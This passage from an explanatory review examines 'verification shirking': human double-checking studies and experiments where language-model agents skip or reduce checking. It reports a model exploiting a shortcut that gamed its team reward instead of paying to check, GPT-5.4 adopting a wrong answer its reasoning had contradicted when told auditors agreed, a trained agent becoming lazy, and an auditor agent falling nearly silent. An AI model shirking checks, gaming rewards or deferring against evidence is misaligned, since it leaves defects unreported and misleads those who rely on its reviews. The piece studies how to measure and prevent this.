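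One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks on the defects it had found. The inspection was fake, and the researchers controlled the marks. The marks were perfect for three blocks but omitted five defects in the fourth.

Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Their recorded activity did not show this difference. Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board and sped up from around 19 seconds per board to 11. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They compare this to a study in which pilots looked at a cockpit display but did not notice that the flight mode was wrong.

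The evidence for this difference is fairly weak because it comes from only five defects, and the reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers had predicted that the robot group would find fewer defects, which makes a one-sided test easier to defend, but they had also predicted that the group would search less, and it did not.

Inattention roughly doubled the number of escaped defects, but the second check kept most of its benefit. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and the student who followed it reduced that to 1.7. A student as attentive as those working alone would have reduced it to about 0.8. This assumes that students did not remove any correct marks.

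Nurses can also check the right step and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that were still correctable when nurses double-checked the drug, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but did not recognize that it was wrong. A log of completed steps would have shown nothing wrong in those cases. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, likewise warns that a documented check was not necessarily independent or attentive.

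The same caution applies to records of which files a reviewing agent opened. The share of known defects that the agent finds is a better measure of its diligence.

### When few defects remain

The circuit-board result has another possible explanation. People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, even if they have no partner. In the group working alone, about 26% of boards had a defect for the student to find. In the robot group, no board had an unmarked defect during the first three blocks, and at most 5 of the 80 boards in the last block did. Before the last block, students in the robot group had searched for about an hour without finding anything the robot had missed. A testing agent that sees only approved changes is in a similar position.

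The rarity of defects could lead people to give up each search sooner, but students in the robot group searched for as long as the others. Rarity could also make people slower to recognise a defect or less willing to report one, and the experiment doesn't rule this out because search time would stay the same. A similar doubt applies to the experiment with chemical products, since a second inspector has few defects left to find after a nearly perfect first inspector.

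A third group of students could have separated the two explanations by inspecting boards alone. Their boards would have had as few defects as the robot had left, and they would not have known that the rest had been removed. If they had also found about 3.3 of the five defects, the rarity of defects would have been enough to explain the result. If they had found about 4.2, the cause would have been the robot partner.

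Experiments in which two people monitor the same system at the same time avoid this problem. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the automation never failed, so failures were equally rare in both groups. Yet people with a partner checked a quarter fewer diagnoses. They couldn't have been deferring to their partner's findings, because they never saw them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of verification shirking than the circuit-board study, although it could not show whether defects escaped.

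The two explanations also call for different remedies. Making one checker solely responsible should reduce shirking but would do little about the rarity of defects. Planting more defects could help with both, because it also makes defects more common.

A second check can still help when targets are rare. *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two experiments by Corbett and Munneke, one on airport screening and one on mammograms. They combined the judgements of two people who did not know they were working together, and found a large improvement in detection. In the airport experiment, 16 people with no screening experience saw each image for only half a second, so they had little opportunity to skim. They also had no reason to rely on a partner they didn't know about. The result shows how much a second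 check can add when effort hardly varies, but not whether people would keep up that effort if they knew about each other.

### Nurses checking medicines

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial that compared single and double checks when errors were equally common. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give medicines that contained planted errors. Either one nurse checked the medicines or both checked them separately. The researchers randomised the order of these two procedures and the sets of medicines.

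| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two checking independently |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Two nurses found more errors than one overall, but fewer than expected if they missed errors independently. If each finds 66.3% of errors, two independent nurses should find about 89%.

Social loafing accounts for some of the shortfall. The researchers compared how well nurses detected errors when checking alone and when checking first in a pair. A first checker has no earlier verdict to copy, so deference can't explain a decline. Westbrook (2026), who led the trial, writes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that nurses were 10% less likely to find planted errors when working in pairs. If that applied equally to both nurses, the pair should still have found about 84%. The other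 six percentage points of the shortfall must have a different cause. The second nurse may have loafed more than the first, or some errors may have been hard for both to see, which could have reduced detection as much as loafing did.

Less experienced nurses loafed more. They found 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers, and double-checking brought them no significant improvement, since the decline from 73% to 67% could easily be chance. More experienced nurses improved considerably with double-checking, though they had more room to improve because they found fewer errors alone. It is unclear why experience made such a difference. For everyone, independent double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

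In ordinary hospital work, nurses seldom double-check each other's work independently. Westbrook also describes a study at a children's hospital in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 received one. For 3,296 doses, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

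There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These similar rates don't show that double-checking is useless. Few doses were given without a double-check, and after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers could not rule out a 35% reduction in the odds of an error, or a 21% increase. The count also included departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital policy, some of which a second nurse may not have been looking for.

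The study also does not show shirking, because nobody measured how carefully either nurse looked. A nurse who hears the answer before checking it may look carefully but still see what the colleague suggested, which is closer to deference than to shirking.

Double-checking was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses did it for 416 of them. The error rate for those 416 was 29 per 100 doses, compared with 37 for doses that only one nurse checked. A second check may work better when a nurse asks for it because something seems uncertain. But nurses who ask for checks may also be more careful in general.

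Other hospital research is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, identified three of good quality. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* recounts an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

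Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors over 40 months. But experienced nurses in her own trial found far more errors when they checked independently, which is a reason for caution. She answers that nurses considered independent checks impractical on busy wards. This objection is strong in a hospital, where a second check interrupts someone else's work, but weak for software agents, which can check the same change separately without interrupting anyone.

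### What carries over to language models

These effects are probably not the same size in language models. In the Berlin experiments, people had other jobs to do and could become bored, and they learned over time that the system or the partner was reliable. An agent that doesn't remember earlier checks can't learn this from experience, but telling it in the prompt that the other checker rarely misses anything might have a similar effect.

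It is also uncertain whether promising individual feedback would work with a language model. People may have checked more because they cared how they would look or wanted to know how well they had done. A model might imitate that response or ignore the promise.

The experimental methods apply better to language models. A person can't inspect the same circuit board twice as if it were new, so these experiments had to compare different people or different sets of defects. A language model can review the same code change hundreds of times from the same starting point. A researcher can include or omit one sentence in the prompt, such as one saying that a testing agent will check the code next, and compare how many planted defects the model finds. Since the code is the same in both cases, rarer defects could not explain a difference, and hiding the other agent's verdict would rule out deference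 to it.

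## Experiments on whether language models withhold checking effort

No published study appears to have tested whether a reviewing agent checks less carefully when it can rely on a testing agent to catch defects. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close. In one, a model can give up part of its own reward to uncover a danger that threatens a teammate. In the other, a model reads in its prompt that auditors will check its answer, and sometimes that they have already agreed on a wrong one.

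### Paying to warn a teammate

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) turned Holmström's problem of hidden effort in teams into a text game, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the basic version, two agents each own a case, a list of options with visible values. One option in each case is unsafe, but the owner can't see which. Both agents need to end up with the most valuable safe option in their own case.

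The agents first see their cases. At the work stage, each agent either answers an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pays 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case. An agent that has paid can then post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Finally, each agent reads the board and chooses an option. A correct choice earns 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if everyone chooses correctly.

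Suppose the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe. Without a warning, the agent would probably choose it. Only the second agent can find out about the danger, and doing so means giving up 0.35 as well as paying 0.10. If the agents pass on and follow warnings correctly, and can't guess the danger without one, the payoffs are:

| This agent | Other agent pays | Other agent doesn't pay |
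|---|---|---|
| Pays | 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Doesn't pay | 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 | 0.35 |

There are two pure equilibria, one in which both agents check and one in which neither does. Checking is the better choice only if an agent is more than 90% sure the other will check too.

A diligent partner gives an agent a reason to skim in the checkers' game, whereas a partner who helps in Malenfant's game gives it a reason to help too, because the 0.50 is awarded only if every agent chooses correctly. The agents' efforts are complements, and nobody else can reveal the danger if the responsible agent doesn't. The game can therefore test whether a model responds to the private cost of helping and to its share of the credit, but not whether it checks less because another agent is checking the same change.

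### How closely models followed their own payoffs

To isolate the private incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always paid and always acted correctly on warnings. The model's own choice then decided whether the team succeeded. Success was worth 1 to the two agents together, and Malenfant varied the model's share of this, *α*. Paying earned the model *α* but lost it the local reward of 0.35 and the fee *k*, so it was privately worthwhile only if

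*α* > 0.35 + *k*

With a fee of 0.10, the model needed more than 45% of the team reward to benefit from paying. With a smaller share, it lost out by paying, even though the team gained 1 for a sacrifice of 0.45.

Each model made 3,015 decisions, spread over nine different fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from mostly refusing to mostly paying at almost exactly the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013. The error was 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The switch was sharp:

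| Model | Paid when it would lose 0.05 | Paid when it would break even | Paid when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Other models often paid against their own interest. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, paid in 97.9% of the decisions in which paying left it worse off, and Opus paid in 46.3%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 paid more than half the time at every share and fee, though more often when its share was high. All five models identified the more profitable choice at least 99.7% of the time, so misread payoffs do not explain these decisions. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

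Opus paid in only 15% of decisions just below the boundary but in 46% of all losing decisions, so it must have paid more often when it had more to lose. The average error of 0.030 therefore makes Opus look more self-interested than it was. Malenfant interprets its behaviour as a local switch within a broader policy that prioritises safety.

The results for Sol and Nemotron are the best evidence so far that a language model will withhold effort that helps the team when making that effort would lower its own payoff. They also suggest that an owner could create moral hazard by writing costs and penalties into a checker's prompt. However, the game states the payoffs explicitly, which ordinary review instructions seldom do, and it treats effort as one yes-or-no choice, whereas a reviewing agent decides many times how much further to look.

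### Live partners and larger groups

Malenfant also had copies of each model play together, with no script, and raised the fee. The table shows how often the agents paid.

| Fee | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Muse Spark 1.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 49% | 77% | 56% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 36% | 52% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 31% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
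| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 24% | 3% | 0% |

When the fee is above 0.15, an agent does better by refusing even if it is certain that its partner will pay, but until the fee reaches 0.30, both agents do better if both pay than if neither does. Sol still paid most of the time in this range, so it cooperated more with a live partner than its behaviour with the script would suggest. Fable cooperated much less, paying in only 27% of cases when the fee was 0.10. One possible reason is that the script guaranteed that a warning would lead to success, while a live partner might fail to pay and waste the effort.

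Not all of these declines show that a model weighed costs. Muse never collected the local reward it could have had by refusing to pay, and the share of its agents that gave usable replies at every stage fell from 72% to 3% as the fee rose from 0 to 0.40. Nemotron's replies also became less usable. Sol and Opus gave valid replies throughout, so their figures are easier to interpret.

In larger groups, the agents form a ring, and each can reveal the danger only to the next. Sol paid almost as often in groups of ten (96%) as in pairs (100%). All ten agents chose correctly in 69% of games, about the rate expected if each were independently right 96% of the time (0.96¹⁰ = 66%). Nemotron paid between 37% and 50% of the time at every group size. Muse's rate fell from 48% to 18%, again with many invalid replies.

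Opus changed the most with group size, paying 90% of the time in pairs, 38% in groups of five and 15% in groups of ten. No agent in the ring could do another's job, which separates this drop from the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists find in people, though it resembles it. The team reward is also harder to win in a larger group. With ten agents, paying is worthwhile only if each of the others pays with a probability above 98.8%. Opus may have paid less often because it expected the others to fail, unlike a shirking checker, which relaxes because it trusts its partner to catch the defects.

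### A shortcut that replaced the checking

Malenfant then tried to improve the models' play with GEPA, in which a model reads records of its own games and their scores, then rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of opportunities in which Muse paid to uncover the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Muse had found that the most valuable option in the standard version of the game is always the unsafe one. The prompt doesn't mention this, but a model can infer it from enough scored games. Three separate runs of the method each produced instructions for Muse to treat the most valuable option as unsafe and take the second most valuable.

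Malenfant kept these instructions fixed and changed how danger related to an option's value. When the two were no longer linked, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero, because the most valuable option was now the right answer. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of those games, respectively.

Opus also reached 100% success with three different sets of instructions. One set told it to pay every time, and Opus kept succeeding when the regularity changed. The other two sets used the shortcut and failed in the same way as Muse's. An owner who looked only at success in the standard game couldn't have told the three sets apart.

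A reviewing agent might learn from graded attempts that defects are usually in the longest file, and stop opening the others. This would look like shirking in its logs, but the agent would be skipping those files because it expects the defects to be elsewhere, rather than because it relies on a second checker.

To prevent such shortcuts, Malenfant designed another method, CREDIT, which presents each case in four versions that look identical but have different dangers, so no rule based on the visible values can solve them all. It is meant to reward paying for information only when the information improves the outcome. After this, Muse and Opus paid in every game and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe.

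Opus paid for warnings every time, even when the least valuable option was the unsafe one and it would have done just as well without them. Getting smaller models to pay solved only part of the problem, because they had trouble using what they paid for. After CREDIT, OLMo-7B paid 99% of the time in the standard game, but its teams succeeded in only 42% of games. In a separate experiment, training on scripted examples raised Qwen3-0.6B's payment rate from 0.4% to 74.5%, but its team success rate was only 0.7%.

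### When auditors endorse a wrong answer

The prompts in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* mention others who will check the model's work, which is closer to the position of a reviewing agent whose work goes on to a tester. The model has to find an identification code by following three linked facts through about 500 tokens of irrelevant log entries. Every prompt also contains a wrong code, presented as an unverified guess.

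The puzzle is embedded in text from one of three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (software issues) or Multi-Challenge (long conversations). This text is only background, so the SWE-bench results don't measure coding skill.

Most prompts include a statement that one, two, three or five named models will evaluate the answer and correct any logical errors. These auditors don't exist. Prompts that name at least two auditors also include a claim that they have unanimously agreed on the wrong code. The researchers tested three models on 300 texts with 25 line-ups of auditors, for a total of 22,500 runs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

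| Model and background text | No auditors | One, with no stated view | Two, endorsing the wrong code | Five, endorsing the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
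| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Endorsement by the auditors led to steep falls for GPT-5.4 and smaller ones for Gemini, but made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The results for a single auditor are more relevant to shirking, because the model is told that someone will correct mistakes but sees no verdict to copy. In eight of the nine rows, accuracy changed by 4 percentage points or less, so the prospect of a later check usually had little effect.

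The exception was GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs, so it usually failed without copying. It may have put in less effort because an auditor would correct its answer, which would be shirking, or it may have responded to the surrounding conversation and not attempted the puzzle. Claude's results make the second explanation plausible. On the same background, Claude failed about half the time even without auditors, and its scores suggest that it usually either solved the puzzle completely or didn't attempt it. The study didn't record token use or time, which might have helped to separate the two explanations.

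The design also does not separate the effect of group size from that of the false verdict, because every group of two or more auditors endorses the wrong code. Prompts with two, three or five auditors who had expressed no view would have tested whether models, like people, try less hard when more others share the responsibility.

### How much of the fall is deference

When auditors endorsed the wrong code on SWE-bench, most failures came from models deferring to them. With two auditors, GPT-5.4 was wrong in 77% of runs and adopted the auditors' code in 74%. On GAIA, it was wrong in 57% and adopted the code in 46%. The prompt also contained the code in runs without auditors, but no model adopted it in more than 2% of those runs, so the claim that others had agreed on it changed the answers.

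GPT-5.4 also sometimes worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one. A model from a different company scored GPT-5.4's reasoning by how many of the three linked facts it contained, from 1 for none to 5 for all. On SWE-bench, the average score was 4.94 with no auditors. When the prompt named Claude and then GPT as auditors, the average was 3.55, and only 21% of answers were correct. Even if every correct answer scored 5, the wrong ones averaged about 3.2, near the middle of the scale, so in many of them the model had evidently found at least some of the linked facts.

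The researchers divide the score of 3.55 by 5 and treat the result as 71% valid reasoning. That is somewhat too high because the scale starts at 1, so reasoning that cites no facts would count as 20% valid. Measuring from the bottom of the scale gives 64%, which is still far above the 21% of answers that were correct.

GPT-5.4 may also have been loafing to some extent, since it cited about a third less of the evidence with auditors than without them. It may have searched less carefully, or it may have found the remaining facts and left them out because they contradicted its answer. The results from the other two backgrounds don't show which happened, because GPT-5.4 cited hardly any evidence in them even when it worked without auditors and got nearly everything right.

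Two further results fit deference better than shirking. First, if models relaxed because others shared the responsibility, adding auditors should have lowered accuracy. Instead, accuracy was lowest with two auditors and then rose in five of the six rows for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, although the line-ups of auditors also varied. Second, accuracy depended on the order in which the prompt named two auditors, which shouldn't affect how many mistakes they would catch. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 was right 37% of the time when the prompt named Claude before GPT, and 61% when it named GPT first.

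The researchers conclude that a review stage with three or five reviewers would lower GPT-5.4's accuracy more than a single reviewer would. This goes beyond their evidence, because their auditors never checked anything and always endorsed the wrong answer when in groups. In a real pipeline, extra reviewers would find some defects.

Telling agents to watch one another for poor work can reduce their output. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini run a kitchen in a version of the video game Overcooked. In some games, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave, and its teammates eventually named it in about nine games out of ten. But telling the agents to identify whoever was causing problems reduced output by 37.5% in games where nobody was misbehaving. The misbehaviour was scripted, so the experiment didn't test whether agents slack off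 by themselves. The drop in output suggests that a reviewing agent told to look for signs of a lazy tester might pay less attention to the code.

### An experiment that would measure shirking

Malenfant's game would become a test of shirking with a small change: two agents could reveal the same danger, and a warning from either would be enough. A second payment would then add nothing, and the payoffs would resemble the volunteer's dilemma. This would be fairly easy to run because the code is public. However, it would test only a single choice, and the main question is how carefully an agent reads and tests real code.

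For that, a researcher could give a reviewing agent the same set of code changes several times, each time with a different statement in the prompt:

| What the prompt says | What the result would help to show |
|---|---|
| Nobody else will check this change | Effort under sole responsibility |
| Nothing about other agents | The agent's default effort |
| A documentation agent will work on this change next | The effect of mentioning any other agent |
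| A testing agent that finds 95% of defects will check next | Reliance on a good partner |
| A testing agent that finds 20% of defects will check next | Reliance on a poor partner |
| A testing agent has already checked, and its result is hidden | The effect of going second |
| A testing agent has already checked and passed the change | Deference, when compared with the hidden result |

The comparison between the good and poor testing agents is the most informative, because the two prompts differ only in the share of defects the tester finds. In the shop, when the tester finds 95% of defects, a diligent review saves the reviewing agent an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.08 in penalties. When the tester finds 20%, it saves 1.28. The review costs 1, so an agent that followed these incentives would skim in the first case and check in the second. An agent that became careless whenever its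 prompt mentioned a tester would behave the same way in both.

The researcher should run the experiment once with ordinary review instructions and once with the costs and penalties stated. Sol and Nemotron followed explicit payoffs closely in Malenfant's game, so they might well shirk in the second version. If they checked diligently with ordinary instructions, an owner could prevent the shirking by leaving payoffs out of the prompt.

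The main measure should be the share of seeded defects that the reviewing agent finds. The number of files it opens, tests it runs and tokens it uses can help explain any difference in that share. Some of the changes it reviews should have no defects, to expose an agent that objects to everything. After giving its verdict, the agent should list everything suspicious it noticed. Otherwise, researchers could not distinguish a defect it missed from one it noticed but left for the tester to report.

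The experiment has to be large enough to detect fairly small effects. If two checkers each find 75% of defects when they could find 80%, and their misses are independent, the share of defects that both miss rises from 4% to 6.25%. An experiment would need about 1,100 seeded defects per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, if each prompt used a separate set. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 300. Using the same changes with every prompt should reduce both numbers. Running one change hundreds of times is a poor substitute for using many different changes, because a model may find a given defect on nearly every attempt or almost never.

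The experiment should also cover several models, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted very differently to the same auditors. A longer version could study agents that carry notes from one change to the next. The tester would catch every defect in the first 50 changes and then start missing some. A control group would see the same changes with the same number of remaining defects, but its notes would not mention a tester. If the agents whose notes recorded a reliable tester then missed more defects than the control group, they would have learned to rely on the tester, and habituation alone could not explain the difference.

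## Experiments that train agents to work or check together

Training can make a language model skim habitually, whether or not the prompt gives it a reason to. No published experiment appears to have trained a reviewing agent and a testing agent together to see whether one leaves the work to the other. The closest experiments train a planner with a problem solver, or a code writer with a single checker.

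### What a shared reward leaves out

Most of these experiments train agents with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. When two agents produce an attempt together, the simplest approach is to give both the same score, so an agent that did nothing in a successful attempt gets as much credit as its partner. The difficulty of working out whose actions earned the score is known as the credit assignment problem.

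Suppose the shop trains its reviewing agent this way beside a diligent testing agent, and an attempt scores 1 whenever no defect escapes. The reviewing agent makes eight attempts at each change, reading carefully in four and skimming in four. If the change has no defect, all eight score 1 and the agent learns nothing from them. If it has one, the pair catches it 96% of the time after a careful review and 80% of the time after a skimmed one, so all eight attempts score 1 in 35% of cases. Across all changes, only 13% produce any difference in scores, and even then some skimmed attempts score 1.

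Careful reading still scores higher on average, so a shared score alone does not train an agent to skim. But even a small penalty for using tokens could outweigh that advantage. Pressure to do less can also come from the training method's arithmetic.

### A partner that stopped contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "lazy agent" in ReMA, an existing method for training two agents to solve maths problems. A planning agent sets the next step and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both are the same model with different instructions. They take turns until they reach an answer, and every turn gets the same credit for the result. After training, the reasoning agent often summarised or copied the planner's text, or wrote nothing, and the planner did most of the reasoning.

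The researchers measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to one message and comparing its predictions for the next message with and without the block. If the predictions barely changed, the blocked message had little causal influence.

In an untrained pair, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner, and over a full training run its influence fell almost to zero. An instruction not to give trivial responses narrowed the gap, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The pair solved 75.0% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 before training, 74.4% after it, and 75.6% with the extra instruction. These scores differ by only three to six problems, which could easily be chance, so the change in influence is better evidence of laziness.

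Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a step that divides the credit for an attempt by its number of turns, meant to stop long attempts from dominating. If the pair can reach the same correct answer in two turns or four, each turn of the short attempt gets half the credit and each turn of the long one gets a quarter, so training reinforces the short attempt's choices more strongly. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent took fewer turns. A reviewing agent trained this way would have a similar incentive to approve a change at once, since an objection starts another round with the author.

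This explanation is incomplete. The researchers say that when both attempts fail, training penalises the short one less. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by two instead of four leaves a larger penalty on each turn. The bias therefore favours short attempts only when they succeed. In addition, removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards. The first is for messages that influence the next one. Because a message's influence may depend on its wording, the method averages over messages with similar meanings from other attempts. The second teaches the reasoning agent when to discard its earlier work and restart. The agent earns this reward for restarting if ignoring the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

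The researchers tested the method on two small open models, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table gives average scores on seven sets of maths problems.

| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

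The ReMA pair did worse than a single trained agent, and the Dr. MAMR pair did better. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder sets, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full method. It scored 47.9% when the researchers kept the division by turns, 45.3% without the influence reward and 50.6% without restarts.

This shows that training with a shared reward can leave one agent doing nearly everything. It is not verification shirking, because the reasoning agent's job was to solve the problem, not to check work that another agent would also check. The remedy of rewarding influence would be risky for a reviewing agent, because it might produce more objections instead of more careful reading. A careful check of a sound change ends in an approval that alters nothing, so it looks as lazy as a skimmed check, while a mistaken objection has a lot of influence.

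### How a heavier penalty can reduce auditing

Giving each agent its own reward makes credit easier to assign, but the two agents then respond to each other's incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a solver that writes an answer and an auditor that decides whether to check it. The solver gains something from a bad answer, such as the approval that a persuasive guess can earn, but is penalized if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, but loses some reward for every audit and more if the answer was good.

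Suppose a solver gains 1 for a bad answer and loses 2 if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains 4 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit, and loses another 1 if the audited answer is good. This game has no pure equilibrium. If every answer is good, the auditor does better by not auditing, and the solver then does better by giving bad answers. The auditor then does better by auditing, which makes good answers the better choice for the solver again.

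In the mixed equilibrium, the solver is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain from a bad answer, which happens when the auditor checks 50% of answers (0.5 × 2 = 1). The auditor is indifferent when 60% of answers are good, because an audit then earns 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 0. In general:

share of answers audited = gain from a bad answer / penalty

share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + loss from auditing a good answer)

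If the shop doubles the penalty to 4, auditing 25% of answers is enough to leave the solver indifferent, so the auditor checks half as often. The share of good answers doesn't change, because it depends only on the auditor's rewards.

| Solver's penalty | Auditor's reward for a catch | Answers audited | Bad answers | Bad answers that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
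| 4 | 4 | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 9 | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Raising the penalty therefore lets more bad answers through, while raising the auditor's reward for catching them lets fewer through, even though the auditor checks no more often.

Economists call this effect of the penalty the paradox of penalties, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim it as new. They also warn against relying on the formula. In the laboratory experiments they cite, heavier punishment reduced inspections, as the equilibrium predicts, but it also deterred offenders more than predicted. In the shop, a heavier penalty on the writing agent would plausibly make its checkers check less, much as a better writing agent did in the game between two checkers.

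### Changing the rewards during training

The owner would prefer that the solver give good answers without any audits, but this isn't an equilibrium with fixed rewards. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed the rewards as the agents learned. They trained two copies of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver writes a Python program or declines the task. The auditor sees the program and either writes one test to expose a bug or stays silent. Trusted tests then determine whether the program was correct.

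The method sets the owner's values separately from the agents' rewards. A correct program that the auditor doesn't flag is worth 1 to the owner, a caught bug 0.5, a declined task 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1. A controller chooses one of eight reward settings, such as one that gives a larger reward for declining or one that penalises missed bugs more heavily. The solver trains under that setting for 75 steps, then the auditor does the same. The controller scores the pair on other tasks by the owner's values and chooses the next setting. It favours settings that recently scored well but keeps trying those it has less data on. The full run had 80 rounds.

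The researchers compared this with two pairs trained under fixed rewards and with a solver trained alone for the same total number of steps. For tasks held out from training, the table shows what they call the hallucination rate, the share of all responses that were wrong programs.

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Start of the adaptive run | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Pair, every reward 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
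| Pair, default rewards | 59.8% |
| Pair, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues report the fall from 59.8% to 28.6% as a 52% reduction. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the share of wrong programs fell from 84.0% with the 0-or-1 rewards to 56.8% with adaptive rewards, a 32% reduction.

Most of the improvement came from declining tasks. When the researchers forced the trained solver to attempt every task, about 58% of its programs failed on the held-out tasks and 85% on LiveCodeBench, close to the rates before training. The solver mostly declined tasks it would have failed: 86% of its forced attempts at those tasks failed on the held-out set and 99% on LiveCodeBench. But on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer tasks overall than the solver trained with 0-or-1 rewards, and by the owner's values it did worse than the untrained model.

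Rewarding a solver for declining tasks is not enough to produce this selective behaviour. When a solver was trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks and all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks.

With the default rewards, the auditor almost stopped checking, staying silent on 99.7% of programs partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the penalty paradox, arguing that auditing became less worthwhile as the solver improved. But about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out tasks were still wrong at the end, so the auditor had many bugs to find.

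The default rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The auditor lost nothing by staying silent, but it lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong and one in five of the auditor's tests is invalid. Even with no false alarms, its valid tests would have to catch about 89% of bugs for testing to earn more than silence. Once the auditor went silent, the solver had no reason to be careful either, because an uncaught wrong program earned it 0.1, the same as declining.

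The researchers suggest sending a random sample of unflagged answers to a separate judge, without telling either agent which ones. The auditor could then lose something by not flagging an answer. This extends the random audits described earlier, but the researchers did not test it in their experiments.

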